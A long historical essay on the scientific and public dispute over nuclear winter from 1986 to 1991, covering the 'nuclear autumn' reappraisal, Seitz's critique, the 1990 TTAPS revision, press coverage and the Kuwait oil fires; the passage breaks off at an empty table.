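In 1986 the General Accounting Office concluded that nuclear winter was plausible. Its staff reviewed the literature and interviewed scientists and policy analysts but did not estimate smoke or temperatures themselves, so the conclusion reflected existing opinion and added no new physical evidence. The auditors named three areas of uncertainty: nobody could know the targets, weapons and weather of a future war; research had yielded little information about how smoke from its fires would affect sunlight; and computer models represented the atmosphere with limited accuracy, especially under such a disturbance. A new federal programme was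 meant to coordinate the government laboratories' work on these problems, but the auditors found that its plan lacked the controls needed to do so across agencies.

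## Did the 1986 reappraisal turn nuclear winter into nuclear autumn?

In the summer of 1986, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider of NCAR, who had helped build the case for nuclear winter, withdrew part of it in *Foreign Affairs*, where Sagan had argued for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals. *Nuclear winter reappraised* (Thompson and Schneider, 1986) relied on newer runs of the NCAR model, which included the smoke's movement and infrared effect.

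The runs that Thompson and two colleagues published in 1987 show roughly how much milder the result was. Land in the middle latitudes cooled by some 10 to 15 °C in July, whereas the TTAPS baseline, once corrected for the oceans, had continental interiors cooling by about 25 °C. *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'* (Seitz 1986) reports that Schneider had already given a figure similar to the 1987 result in a talk at NASA's Ames Research Center in February 1986. He said that after a war of 6,500 Mt, July temperatures in the middle of the United States might be above 50 °F (10 °C). A normal July there averages about 24 °C, so the drop would be up to 14 °C.

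Thompson and Schneider wrote that the "global apocalyptic conclusions" of the original hypothesis now had "a vanishingly low level of probability", in a sentence Seitz quotes. They rejected the idea that a nuclear war might exterminate humanity, and the idea of a sharp threshold between wars that would wreck the climate and wars that would not. They still expected serious harm, above all to farming in countries far from the fighting.

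"Vanishingly low" was a judgement, since no climate model can calculate the probability of extinction, but it was reasonable because nobody had shown how everyone would die. Brian Martin, an Australian social scientist who studied the dispute, noticed that Ehrlich and colleagues raised human extinction only in the summary and conclusion of their 1983 paper. In *Nuclear winter: science and politics* (1988), he offered Tasmania as a counterexample. The island is in the Southern Hemisphere, where the cooling would be mildest, and it has hydroelectric power for heat and enough sheep to help a small population through a failed harvest.

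Thompson and Schneider still expected harm close to what SCOPE had described in 1985. SCOPE's reviewers concluded that more people might die in countries outside the war than in those fighting it, mainly from hunger.

### The phrase "nuclear autumn"

Martin credits Thompson and Schneider with the view that "nuclear autumn" described the likely effects better than "nuclear winter". Some later accounts credit Thompson alone, for a filmed interview. The American pun, "nuclear fall", was in print by 12 August 1986, when *Eos*, the newspaper of the American Geophysical Union, ran "Nuclear winter, or nuclear fall?". SCOPE had already compared the summer after a war to autumn or early winter in 1985, and had meant it as a grave warning.

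Thompson and Schneider did not mean the phrase as a retraction either. Schneider wrote to the *Wall Street Journal* within three weeks after it published Seitz's article. Martin cites this letter as evidence that the two men objected to being read as rejecting the basic points about nuclear winter. He also cites "Severe global-scale nuclear war effects reaffirmed", a statement from a SCOPE workshop in Bangkok in February 1987.

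Thompson and Schneider could not control how others used their work. A later account from the Independent Institute, an American free-market research group, lists Schneider and Seitz among the critics who found flaws in the hypothesis. Robock and Toon, quoted on Andrew Sullivan's blog in 2009, counted "nuclear autumn" among the public's "incorrect impressions".

"Nuclear autumn" was a roughly accurate description of average temperatures after a summer war. It was misleading about the consequences, because most people think of autumn as coming after the crops have ripened, and a summer war would bring the cold while they were still growing.

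### What an autumn in July would do to maize

Maize barely grows below about 10 °C. Agronomists therefore measure its progress in degree-days, adding up how far each day's average temperature exceeds 10 °C. Suppose, for illustration, that a variety needs 1,500 degree-days to ripen and the season lasts 120 days at an average of 22.5 °C. Each day contributes an average of 12.5 degree-days, so the crop ripens on the last day.

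| Cooling during the season | Degree-days | Share of what the crop needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 × 12.5 = 1,500 | 100% |
| 3 °C for all 120 days | 120 × 9.5 = 1,140 | 76% |
| 12 °C for 30 days | 90 × 12.5 + 30 × 0.5 = 1,140 | 76% |
| 30 °C for 30 days | 90 × 12.5 + 30 × 0 = 1,125 | 75% |

Growth almost stops at 12 °C below normal, so the additional cooling in the last line removes hardly any more degree-days, though it would kill the plant by freezing it. A much smaller cooling that lasts all season does the same damage as a month of autumn. To make up the missing 360 degree-days, the crop would need another 29 days of summer warmth, or 72 days at an autumn average of 15 °C, and frost would usually come before then.

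A real crop would probably do worse than this because it would also get less light and could face frost at night, even with an average temperature of 10.5 °C. But a war after the harvest would spare that year's crop, and a failed harvest does not mean that everyone starves. Martin criticised Ehrlich and colleagues for ignoring how people could adapt. Rich countries could make their stores last much longer by eating grain instead of meat, and poor countries could grow food on land used for export crops.

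### Seitz's attack on the physics

Russell Seitz, then at Harvard University's Center for International Affairs, thought Thompson and Schneider had refuted the theory. He published a long attack on nuclear winter in *The National Interest*, a foreign-policy quarterly, in autumn 1986, and the *Wall Street Journal* printed a shorter version on 5 November. He argued that the physics was poor and that activists had used advertising to promote the theory.

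Much of what he wrote about the 1983 model was true. He called its Earth a "featureless, bone-dry billiard ball", with constant sunlight at a third of full strength and no winds, geography or patchy cloud. But TTAPS had allowed for the missing oceans in their text. Newer models that included oceans and winds still showed land cooling by roughly 10 to 20 °C in summer.

Seitz was wrong about those newer models. He wrote that their smoke "traveled less far and dissipated more quickly" than in the TTAPS study. In Thompson's 1985 simulation of July conditions, winds carried smoke as far as 30°S, and in the Los Alamos runs self-lofting kept summer smoke in the air for much longer than TTAPS had assumed. Seitz also wrote that the predicted temperatures had become warmer than the cool months in Palm Beach, Florida. Palm Beach averages about 19 °C in January, far above the roughly 10 °C he reported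 from Schneider's talk.

In his best-known argument, he compared the TTAPS assumptions to 40 coin tosses that must all come up heads, which he thought about as unlikely as being dealt a royal flush. The arithmetic is wrong, because the chance of 40 heads is about one in 1.1 trillion, while the chance of a royal flush in five cards is one in 649,740, or about the chance of 19 or 20 heads in a row. The comparison is also poor because the assumptions are not all-or-nothing like coin tosses. The amount of fuel in a city, for example, can be higher or lower than the estimate, and a lower value reduces the cooling without eliminating it. Multiplying uncertain quantities gives a wide range of outcomes, as Levi and Rothman showed, and having many factors does not shrink that range to almost nothing.

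Seitz made a better argument in *Nature* in September 1986, based on the Siberian forest fires of 1915, which burned an area the size of Germany. Summer days under the smoke were about 8 °C cooler, but crop-ruining night frosts did not increase. Modellers badly needed evidence from real fires, but this case cannot settle what would happen after a war, because forest smoke is less black than city smoke and so less likely to rise above the rain.

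He was also right to attack the 100 Mt war. Martin agreed that any militarily realistic use of 100 Mt would burn relatively few cities and probably cause little cooling. He also thought the full set of TTAPS scenarios made nuclear winter look less dependent on targets than it was, because the wars differed greatly in megatons but much less in smoke. MacCracken told him that an early draft had used a baseline war of 10,000 Mt. After comments from other scientists, TTAPS corrected a twofold error in smoke density and changed the baseline to 5,000 Mt. The two changes cancelled out, so the predicted effects stayed the same. That looks suspicious, but 5,000 Mt was not an odd choice, since *Ambio* and Livermore used similar figures.

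Seitz judged that "it was over" by June 1986. Fifteen days after his newspaper article, *Nature* published Joyce Penner's review, *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for 'nuclear winter' studies*, which left both minor and massive effects possible. Her finding is a problem both for Seitz and for people who thought the science was settled the other way. The meteorologist Thomas Malone, for example, wrote in a 1989 letter to *The Scientist* that SCOPE's study, the work of 300 scientists, had "actually resolved" the issue in 1985.

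Seitz kept up the argument for decades. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a post on his blog, includes a reply to Robock that he had published in *Nature* in 2011. In that reply, he contrasted Robock's single-digit fall in temperature with an original "continental cooling" of about −25 °C, but the original figure was a temperature, not a fall in temperature.

### Emanuel, Rathjens and the question of conduct

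Some of the harshest remarks about the promotion of nuclear winter came from people who were not defending nuclear weapons. Seitz quotes George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who chaired the arms-control group Council for a Livable World, as calling nuclear winter "the worst example of the misrepresentation of science to the public" that he could remember. The remark is about what the public had heard, so Rathjens could have made it while still expecting considerable cooling.

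Martin traces much of the quarrel to a disagreement over what researchers should look for. Ehrlich and colleagues wanted decision-makers to know about the scenarios most likely to cause long-term effects. Critics such as Rathjens thought it more appropriate to estimate the most likely outcome. A scientist who wants that estimate will think that one who presents scenarios with long-term effects is exaggerating, particularly if newspapers do not explain the difference.

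Kerry Emanuel wrote in *Towards a scientific exercise* (*Nature*, January 1986) that nuclear winter research had "become notorious for its lack of scientific integrity". His most serious complaints were that researchers had failed to quantify the large uncertainties about fires and smoke, that their global models were highly approximate, and that results had appeared in popular publications before peer review.

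The complaints about uncertainty and early publicity were fair. Approximate models are a weakness in the physics, but using them is a failure of integrity only if scientists hide the approximations. TTAPS had openly called their results imprecise, so Emanuel's evidence did not justify such strong language.

Emanuel called the British smoke simulations a step in turning the research from "a means of political advocacy" into science, and he did not say that nuclear winter was dead. Seitz left out the remark about the simulations and quoted the sentence about integrity without Emanuel's name. He wrote that *Nature* had "pronounced" it, although it came from Emanuel's signed comment. Martin quotes a letter that Schneider, Thompson and Covey published in *Nature* that April, which stated the aim "to refrain from political advocacy".

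### Peer review and the missing passage

Seitz accused TTAPS of avoiding ordinary peer review by showing their work to selected scientists at the closed meeting of April 1983. He reported that Porter & Novelli received an $80,000 retainer before this review began. *Science* had already accepted the paper, so the early publicity does not show that it escaped review. Seitz himself wrote that one passage in the companion paper "failed to pass peer review", so he evidently thought that reviewers at *Science* had properly examined that passage.

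Seitz's most damaging point concerns a quotation. In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan quoted the companion paper, which he had co-written, as saying that an extinction event at least as severe as the one that killed the dinosaurs was likely "in almost any realistic case" of war between the superpowers. Seitz found that these words do not appear in the published paper, which says that human extinction "cannot be excluded". Sagan may have quoted a draft that changed before publication. Even so, readers of *Foreign Affairs* saw a much stronger claim, apparently backed by *Science*, than the scientists had been prepared to publish there.

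Seitz also complained that the 1983 paper left out many details of the model. TTAPS instead referred readers to 136 pages of data "in preparation", which were still unpublished three years later. This was a serious omission in a paper its authors considered urgent, because other groups could test the general idea with their own models but could not fully check the original runs.

He also charged, more broadly, that politics had shaped the science. The two were certainly hard to keep apart. The organisers of the 1983 Washington conference wanted to exclude policy, and when the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader asked about a first strike, Sagan at first declined to discuss it at length. He then answered that if "Nation A" launched such an attack on "Nation B", Nation A would very probably have committed suicide. Martin, who reproduces the exchange, doubts that renaming the countries kept the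 answer out of politics.

But politics had influenced the critics too. Seitz wanted to maintain American military strength and feared that nuclear winter would make NATO less willing to threaten nuclear use. Rueter and Kalil, in *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter* (1991), judged that hawks and doves had both responded ideologically, using the same findings to support opposite policies. A researcher's motives may be a good reason to check the assumptions closely, but they cannot show which assumptions are wrong.

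### The disputed quotations

Seitz quoted several eminent scientists to show that they privately rejected the TTAPS work. Martin wrote to them and asked whether the quotations were correct.

| Scientist | Remark, according to Seitz | Reply to Martin |
|---|---|---|
| Freeman Dyson | "absolutely atrocious piece of science" | Did not believe he had said it, but could not prove it |
| Richard Feynman | The authors did not know what they were talking about | Could not remember the exact words |
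| Jonathan Katz | "Humbug" | Confirmed it |
| Victor Weisskopf | "The science is terrible", but perhaps the psychology is good | Did not remember it; might have said "unreliable" |
| Michael McElroy | "They stacked the deck" | Did not reply |

Only Katz plainly confirmed his quotation. Weisskopf added that nuclear winter was unproved but "rather plausible", a more favorable view than Seitz's readers would have expected of him. Dyson may have been denying the words more than the opinion, since Martin thought a 1988 book by Dyson seemed to confirm Seitz's account of his views. None of the five was an active researcher on nuclear winter, so even accurate quotations would have been weak evidence about the physics.

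The reply from TTAPS was not entirely accurate either. In a letter to the *Wall Street Journal*, they wrote that Weisskopf "forcefully" denied the quotation attributed to him, which is stronger than what he told Martin. They also disputed a story that Seitz attributed to the MIT physicist Kosta Tsipis, in which a Soviet scientist told the April 1983 meeting that its participants were fools playing with toys. TTAPS said that the transcript contained no such remark and that Tsipis "flatly denies the whole thing".

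Tsipis gave a more complicated account in a memo of January 1987. He did remember a Soviet scientist objecting that climate models could not ignore how a war would disturb the atmosphere. The discussion had been about one-dimensional models, and he thought Seitz had made the objection sound as if it covered three-dimensional ones too. (Seitz told Martin the context was clear.) Sagan and Tsipis had agreed on a simpler denial because they thought newspaper readers would struggle with the distinction, and Sagan's published letter simplified the denial further.

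TTAPS defended the peer review of their work and pointed to other studies that supported it. They also questioned whether Seitz was a scientist. In an unpublished letter to *The National Interest*, Turco called him a stock investment consultant "now dabbling in atmospheric physics" who had never been the principal author of a peer-reviewed scientific work. Martin found that Seitz had a Harvard appointment at the time, had earlier been director of technology assessment at an investment firm, and had been the principal author of peer-reviewed work, such as his article on the Siberian fires.

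## What did the original authors conclude in January 1990?

TTAPS answered the scientific criticism most fully in *Climate and Smoke*, a review that *Science* published on 12 January 1990. They concluded that the most likely amount of soot from a full-scale nuclear war would cool land in the northern middle latitudes by an average of 10 to 20 °C in midsummer. Some places would cool by as much as 35 °C, and some regions would fall below freezing in summer. These figures look far milder than the land temperatures of −15 to −25 °C that TTAPS gave in 1983, partly because TTAPS now predicted less cooling and partly because the earlier figures were temperatures, while the new ones were drops in temperature.

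In 1983, the authors began with warheads and targets and ran their own model for several dozen war scenarios. Their 1990 paper mainly reviewed research by others. Scouras and colleagues group it with studies that began with an assumed amount of smoke and release height instead of a detailed war.

### The evidence behind the revision

TTAPS drew on laboratory work, field experiments and computer models at scales from a single plume to the whole globe. Each kind of evidence addressed a different step in the process by which fires would cool the climate.

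In the laboratory, researchers burned materials such as wood, oil and plastic and measured how much smoke they gave off and how much light each gram absorbed. Such measurements helped to move the estimates in opposite directions, towards less smoke but blacker smoke. Turco and Golitsyn's 1988 ranges, 27 to 290 Tg of smoke with each gram absorbing the light that falls on 5 to 9 square metres, show how much remained unsettled. If the smoke spread evenly over the Northern Hemisphere, the two ranges would combine as follows:

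| | Smoke (Tg) | Absorbing area per gram (m²) | Absorption optical depth | Overhead sunlight that escapes absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both values low | 27 | 5 | 0.5 | 59% |
| Both values in the middle | 88 | 6.7 | 2.3 | 10% |
| Both values high | 290 | 9 | 10 | 0.004% |

The middle values are geometric means, which suit quantities that multiply together. The middle values would make a July day very dark, while the low values would leave more than half the sunlight. The "most likely" soot injection in the 1990 paper is therefore a judgement about which part of a wide range is correct.

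Field experiments had improved since 1985, when no research aircraft was available to fly through the smoke at Chapleau. A December 1986 newspaper column, republished by Science Musings (1986), describes scientists flying several aircraft through the smoke of a test fire in California to measure the cloud's volume and how much sunlight it blocked. They got data on a large plume, but the fire burned brush, which contains none of the oil, plastic and asphalt that make city smoke so black.

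Plume models led TTAPS to estimate that rain would remove 10–25% of the smoke at the start, whereas most studies of the mid-1980s had assumed 30–50%. The new estimate was closer to Cotton's simulations of the storm cloud above a burning city. It meant that 75 to 90 Tg of every 100 Tg of smoke would stay in the air, instead of 50 to 70 Tg. This change partly offset the lower estimate of smoke from the fires, but critics who concentrated on fuel seldom mentioned it.

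Drawing on global models, TTAPS reported that 25–40% of the smoke would settle into a stable layer high in the atmosphere and stay there for about a year. If 100 Tg entered the air, 25–40 Tg would remain. If that smoke spread over the whole planet and each gram absorbed the light falling on 5 square metres, it would have an optical depth of 0.25 to 0.4 and would remove 22–32% of overhead sunlight.

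The researchers extrapolated the figure of one year from shorter simulations. The Los Alamos model that first showed sunlight lifting the smoke simulated only 40 days, and Robock and colleagues point out that its atmosphere stopped at 32 kilometres, so the smoke could not rise any higher.

### From soot to temperature

The range of 10 to 20 °C agrees closely with the July runs at Los Alamos, in which 60 Tg of smoke cooled the land by 10 °C and 170 Tg cooled it by 20 °C. It also includes the 10 to 15 °C that Thompson and his colleagues had found with the NCAR model. By January 1990, the scientists who spoke of nuclear winter and those who preferred "nuclear autumn" had overlapping estimates of the average summer cooling, but they still disagreed about what to call it and how much to stress the severe end of the range.

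TTAPS said their result applied only if the superpowers fought a full-scale nuclear war and the fires produced about as much soot as they thought most likely. A climate model cannot test either condition. The season also mattered, because TTAPS expected a winter war to cool the land by only 3 to 4 °C.

| | 1983 paper | 1990 paper | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of model | One column of air, without winds or an ocean | Three-dimensional models from several groups | New |
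| Smoke | About 225 Tg in the baseline war | "Most likely" soot from a full-scale war, within a wide range | Less smoke, but blacker |
| Sunlight | A few per cent of normal, averaged over the hemisphere | From no loss at low latitudes to a loss of about 90% under thick smoke | Milder and uneven |
| Average land temperature | −15 to −25 °C; a fall of 30–35 °C in the baseline war | 10–20 °C below normal in midsummer, northern middle latitudes | Fell |
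| Extreme land temperature | No local figures | Up to 35 °C below normal; below freezing in some regions | Deep cold stayed, but only in places |
| Season | None in the model | Severe in summer, 3–4 °C in winter | New |
| Duration | Below freezing for over a month; still cool after a year because of dust | Worst for one to three months; several degrees cool for one to three years because of soot | Long cooling stayed, with a new cause |
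| Rainfall | No calculation | About 75% less in the middle latitudes after a July war; disrupted monsoons | New |
| Ozone | Damage from gases formed in the fireballs | About half lost, with soot as a further cause | Worse |
| Small wars | 100 Mt on cities could freeze the land for months | No such claim in the abstract | Dropped |
| Stated uncertainty | Results "necessarily imprecise" because of the range of wars and physical values | Open questions about emissions, the properties of smoke and the response of the climate | Stayed |

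### Why the headline figures are hard to compare

The 1983 figures are the lowest temperatures that an inland column of air reached, while the 1990 figures are average drops below normal over a broad region that includes coasts. The 1983 model started at about 13 °C, and Levi and Rothman put the largest drop in the baseline war at about 35 °C, which brings the land temperature to −22 °C.

With the 1983 paper's own correction for the ocean, that fall becomes about 25 °C in the interior and 10 °C near the coast. If half the land counts as interior and half as coast, the average fall is about 17.5 °C, which is within the 1990 range and 2.5 °C above its midpoint of 15 °C. Most of the apparent drop from 1983 to 1990 therefore disappears when the two figures are compared on the same basis. This comparison somewhat understates the reduction, because the 1983 model used sunlight averaged over the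 whole year. A July version would have lost more sunlight and cooled further, so the true reduction between the papers was larger than 2.5 °C.

A normal July in the middle of the United States averages about 24 °C. The cooling of 10 to 20 °C given in the 1990 paper would lower that to between 4 and 14 °C, and the most extreme local cooling, 35 °C, would lower it to −11 °C. The paper therefore described a cold spring or late autumn across most of the farmland, with hard frost in patches, whereas readers in 1983 had pictured hard frost across the whole continent.

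### Rain, ozone and the Southern Hemisphere

The 1990 paper added dangers that a model of a single column of air could not have shown, including the loss of the monsoon. In a normal summer, land heats up faster than the sea, the warm air over land rises, and moist air flows in from the ocean to replace it. Smoke cools the land within days but leaves the sea nearly as warm as before, so the inflow weakens and the rain fails. TTAPS mentioned disrupted monsoons in general terms in their abstract.

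In 1983, TTAPS had already expected ozone loss from nitrogen oxides, which form in the heat of a nuclear fireball. By 1990 both superpowers had moved towards smaller warheads, which might have made the problem less serious because their fireballs do not rise as high. But soot can also reduce ozone. It heats the stratosphere, which speeds up the reactions that destroy ozone, and the rising smoky air pushes ozone-rich air aside. TTAPS estimated an ozone loss of about 50% and a 200% increase in ultraviolet radiation at the ground, to three times the normal dose. The harm would come as the sky cleared and farmers tried to plant again.

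Sunlight heating the soot would also drive winds across the equator and carry smoke south. The authors had raised this possibility in 1983, and in 1990 they described persistent effects in the Southern Hemisphere, supported by three-dimensional models that had simulated smoke moving south.

### Was the paper a retreat?

The 1990 paper retreated from the 1983 one on several points. The average cooling was smaller, even when the figures were converted for a fair comparison, and the projected effects of a war in winter were much less alarming. In the 1983 abstract, TTAPS had written that the threshold for severe effects "may be very low" and had cited the 100 Mt attack on cities. The 1990 abstract has no such example and ties its temperatures to a full-scale exchange. This was a substantial concession, because Sagan's threshold depended largely on the 100 Mt case. The 1990 abstract also ends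 with research priorities, where the earlier one had ended by warning of a serious threat to human survivors and other species.

The authors did not present these changes as concessions. They wrote that "the basic physics of nuclear winter has been reaffirmed" by international assessments and many separate studies. The statement is accurate, but few serious critics had denied the basic physics. Penner's 1986 objection concerned the smoke itself, and agreement that dark smoke cools the ground does not answer it.

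The case against calling it a retreat is that the remaining cooling could still destroy crops. In 1983 Sagan had quoted an estimate that cooling of 12 to 15 °C would destroy American wheat and maize, and that amount is in the middle of the 1990 range. In the earlier degree-day example, a month at 10 °C below normal would leave the maize with 80% of the warmth it needs, and a month at 35 °C below normal would leave it with 75%. The extra 25 °C of cooling would matter a great deal to trees, livestock and people without heating, but much less to that year's maize. The smoke was also likely to last longer than TTAPS had thought in 1983, which makes a second bad harvest more likely.

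The authors also made a different kind of claim. In 1983 they mostly offered scenarios, describing what happened in "many simulated exchanges" under a deliberately wide range of assumptions. In 1990 they gave a central estimate, based on the soot they considered most likely. This made the claim bolder in one respect, although the predicted temperatures were milder. Rathjens and other critics had asked for a most likely outcome, and the one the authors gave was still severe.

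Robock and colleagues judge that the paper showed the main conclusion to be robust. Toon co-wrote both the paper and that judgement, so it is partly his opinion of his own work. Two of the five, Toon and Turco, had not changed their minds eighteen years later. *Environmental consequences of nuclear war* (Toon, Robock and Turco, 2008) states that they and their colleagues "discovered" nuclear winter. The Soviet physics journal *Uspekhi Fizicheskikh Nauk* published the original paper in Russian in March 1991, fourteen months after the revision, with the old figures of −15 to −25 °C still in the abstract.

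In effect, TTAPS gave up the claim that a small war could freeze the continents, reduced its estimate of the cooling after a large one, and kept the conclusion that a large summer war would wreck the northern harvest. Someone who had taken nuclear winter to mean that a small war could freeze the continents could reasonably call the paper a retreat, but there was little reason to call it one if the main worry was famine.

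### Sagan and Turco's book

Two of the authors, Sagan and Turco (1990), restated the whole case for general readers later that year in *A path where no man thought*. The book has 499 pages, including 116 of notes and references. This extensive documentation answered an old complaint that the 1983 paper had referred readers to supporting data that nobody could obtain.

The book sorts nuclear winters into classes of severity, such as "marginal", "nominal" and "extreme". This graded scale suited the newer models much better than the sharp threshold of 1983. In the Los Alamos runs, each near-tripling of the smoke made the land about 10 °C colder, and no point in the series marks the start of nuclear winter. The classes also let the authors discuss a small war without implying that it would have the effects of a large one, a distinction the 100 Mt case had blurred.

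A drawback of their scheme is that "nuclear winter" covers everything from a marginal chill to months of darkness. A defender can always be right that some kind of nuclear winter remains likely while a critic is right that the kind people feared does not, because they are talking about different classes.

Publishers Weekly's 1990 review of *A Path Where No Man Thought* called the book "hope-giving" and said that it set out to refute the critics. The review quoted the warning that "nearly all Americans will die" in a central exchange between the superpowers. That prediction goes well beyond the cooling in *Climate and Smoke*. It also depends on blast, fallout, the collapse of medicine and transport, and how long stored food would last, so no climate model could support it alone. As in 1983, the boldest statement reached the public outside the technical paper.

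On policy, Sagan and Turco proposed cutting the arsenals to a "minimum sufficient" deterrent, a force just large enough to discourage an attack. This kept the aim of Sagan's 1983 article but added a second reason for it. Even if the climatic threshold was too uncertain to guide a treaty, a government could still ask how many weapons deterrence required and get rid of the rest. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Sagan and Turco (1993) argued in *Nuclear winter in the post-Cold War era* that the remaining arsenals were large enough to be a serious threat, and called for massive reductions and a ban on nuclear tests.

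### Ghan's check

Steven Ghan, who had worked on the 1988 Livermore simulations, published *Chronic Climatic Effects* in 1991. It tested the most weakly modelled part of the 1990 paper, which covered the months and years after the first weeks. Most earlier three-dimensional simulations had been short, and many had held sea temperature constant. Ghan connected his atmosphere model to a model of the ocean's mixed layer, the upper water stirred by wind and waves, so that the sea could cool and in turn cool the air.

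According to Scouras and colleagues, the land in these simulations cooled by an average of 10 to 20 °C, the same range that TTAPS had published the year before. The ocean was still up to 5 °C colder than normal 20 months after the smoke entered the air. Sea ice spread, and the monsoons collapsed.

A small, sustained loss of heat could explain the result for the ocean. Cooling a cubic metre of seawater by 1 °C removes about 4 million joules. If the mixed layer is 50 metres deep, cooling it by 5 °C removes about a billion joules from under each square metre. Over 20 months, that is a loss of only 19 watts per square metre, or 8% of the 238 watts of sunlight that the Earth normally absorbs. A thin layer of lingering smoke could cause that loss. The sea would have to regain the same heat before it fully recovered, so the cold could outlast the smoke.

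The sea surface can also cool much faster than this. *Response of the upper ocean to a large summertime injection of smoke* (1987) found that the mixed layer in the middle latitudes would typically cool by 3 to 5 °C and deepen by 25 metres within 30 days. Much of the change came in two or three days of very strong wind during the first week or two. These winds stir up colder water, so the surface cools without the ocean as a whole losing much heat.

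Ghan's work strengthened the finding about monsoons in particular, because the monsoons still failed in a model where the sea cooled as well as the land. In *Mild nuclear winter effects*, Pittock had fixed the sea surface temperature in advance, which a critic could say exaggerated the contrast between cold land and warm sea. The cooling of the sea in Ghan's model should have restored some of the normal contrast. Robock and colleagues add that Ghan's run confirmed Robock's 1984 finding that snow and sea ice prolonged the cooling.

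The comparison left a large gap because Ghan also began with smoke already in the air. The agreement at 10 to 20 °C supports the step from smoke to temperature, but not the assumption that a war would produce that much smoke. The evidence increasingly suggested that it would produce less. In the same year, Bush and colleagues inventoried American cities and found at most about half as much fuel per square metre as the National Research Council had assumed in 1984.

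## How was the 1990 revision reported, and why did many take it as a refutation?

The best-known news report on the 1990 review is Malcolm Browne's *New York Times* article from January 1990, "Nuclear Winter Theorists Pull Back". This report draws on a second-hand source and covers only the headline. Newspaper editors usually write headlines, so this one cannot show how Browne handled the details. "Pull back" was accurate but incomplete. TTAPS had lowered their estimate of the cooling after a large war and no longer claimed that 100 Mt on cities could freeze the continents. But they still expected midsummer temperatures 10 to 20 °C below normal, which the headline omitted.

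The article cannot have started the belief that science had refuted nuclear winter, because that belief was already in print. The historians Jill Lepore, in The New Yorker's *The Atomic Origins of Climate Science* (2017), and Spencer Weart, in the American Institute of Physics' *Wintry Doom* (2022), follow the dispute over several decades without mentioning the article. Not all the coverage in 1990 was about a retreat. Later that year *Publishers Weekly* reviewed Sagan and Turco's book and repeated its warning that nearly all Americans would die.

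### "Thoroughly debunked" in 1989

Eight months before the review, nuclear winter was on the front page of *The Scientist*, a newspaper for researchers. In *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold* (1 May 1989), Fellman reported that the idea was making a comeback in a much less frightening form. He recalled that it had made headlines around the world "before eventually fading from public view", so he already took it for granted that the public had lost interest.

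Readers of *The Scientist* disagreed about where the science stood. Thomas Malone wrote to complain that the article had not said that researchers had already resolved the issue in the theory's favour. Robert Erlich replied that Malone's own source, the 1988 article by Turco and Golitsyn, showed the issue was "far from settled", because the cooling depended heavily on an uncertain amount of smoke. *The Scientist* also ran a letter on "nuclear winter hysterics".

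The clearest early example of the "debunked" reading appeared that September in *Nuclear winter theory gets new lease of life* (McKie, 1989), a short article that a New Zealand newspaper took from the London *Observer*. McKie wrote that nuclear winter "has since been thoroughly debunked" because the computer simulations had too many variables to be reliable, a war would not throw up enough debris, and the debris would not stay up long enough.

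None of these was a refutation. Too many variables are as much a reason to doubt a mild forecast as a severe one. The amount of smoke was in dispute, and Joyce Penner's 1986 review had left both minor and massive effects possible. The evidence mostly contradicted the third point, since in the Los Alamos simulations sunlight lifted summer smoke above the rain and kept much of it in the air for months.

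McKie also overstated the original claim, which made it much easier to debunk. He wrote that there would supposedly be no survivors "from even a small nuclear war", but Ehrlich and colleagues had written only that human extinction "cannot be excluded" after a large one.

The second half of his article reported new evidence in the theory's favour. In a paper in *Nature*, Jenny Nelson had calculated how smoke would affect light if its soot formed irregular clusters instead of the tiny spheres that modellers usually assumed. According to McKie, the clusters made the smoke two or three times as opaque and lowered world temperatures by a further 5 °C. A cloud with an optical depth of 1 lets through 37% of overhead sunlight. Doubling its optical depth cuts that to 14%, and tripling it cuts it to 5%.

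McKie named no study that had done the debunking and used the word in passing, as background to the news. This suggests that the judgement was already common among journalists by 1989, though one article cannot show how widely the public shared it.

### How television had framed the question

Earlier news coverage had done much to make the 1990 revision look like a refutation. Most of the American news clips collected by Retro Report, a documentary producer, treated nuclear winter as either true or false. In December 1984 NBC told viewers that a National Academy of Sciences panel "agreed with Sagan". In March 1985 it announced that the Pentagon had accepted the theory as valid. The Pentagon had accepted only that enough smoke would cool the ground, not that anyone could soon predict by how much.

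On 12 December 1986 CBS reported that one group of scientists expected a nuclear winter, while another expected a "nuclear fall", which the correspondent called "severe, but survivable". Starley Thompson then told viewers that nothing in his simulations led him to believe that human extinction was a real possibility. That was a fair summary of his work, but three years earlier Sagan had told the public, in a short film, that extinction "would be a real possibility". To anyone who had understood nuclear winter to mean human extinction, Thompson seemed to be retracting that claim.

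Those who took the revision as a refutation were right in this narrow sense, because the scientists had withdrawn the most frightening claim, or at least stopped defending it. But they were wrong if they thought that nothing serious remained. MacCracken, whose early models had been milder than those of TTAPS, told Retro Report that the change was "more a matter of nuance and intensity" than of whether the effect was real, and that even a nuclear autumn would damage farming. Frank von Hippel thought much of the public had concluded that the concern was exaggerated and that they could stop worrying.

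Sceptical magazines had been making that case since at least May 1985, when *Reason* asked in a headline how much anyone really knew. By January 1990, readers had been hearing for years that the theory was in trouble, so reports that its authors had lowered their own figures would have sounded like an admission that it was wrong.

### The Kuwait oil fires

A year after the review, oil fires set during the Gulf War seemed to test the theory. Iraqi forces occupying Kuwait began sabotaging oil wells in January 1991 and had set more than 600 on fire by late February. At their peak, the wells burned about 4 to 6 million barrels a day. Firefighters put out the last one on 6 November.

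Three of the scientists most closely associated with nuclear winter expected the smoke to change the climate well beyond the Gulf. Crutzen calculated that it could cover half the Northern Hemisphere. Turco estimated that a month of burning might send three million tonnes of black smoke into the upper atmosphere. Sagan gave his forecast on the ABC programme *Nightline* on 22 January. According to the science magazine Discover (1992), he compared the likely effects to those of the Tambora eruption of 1815, which caused crop failures in North America and Europe the following year. He said such suffering seemed "to be in the cards" for South Asia.

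His main worry was the monsoon, which depends on the summer heating of the Tibetan plateau. Smoke that cooled the plateau by even a couple of degrees might stop the rains and leave hundreds of millions of people without a harvest.

Other scientists publicly disagreed before the outcome was known. S. Fred Singer appeared opposite Sagan on *Nightline* and argued that the smoke would stay low and be washed out by rain within days. Richard Small, who had earlier found that attacks outside cities would cause far less smoke than TTAPS assumed, expected most of the smoke to rise only about 3 kilometres. *Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted*, a 1991 news item in *Science*, reported that the British Meteorological Office and Livermore both predicted little effect on global temperatures but possibly strong cooling nearby. MacCracken, who led the Livermore group, compared the worst plausible cloud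 to the air on a bad day at Los Angeles airport.

| Forecaster | Height of the smoke | Effect |
|---|---|---|
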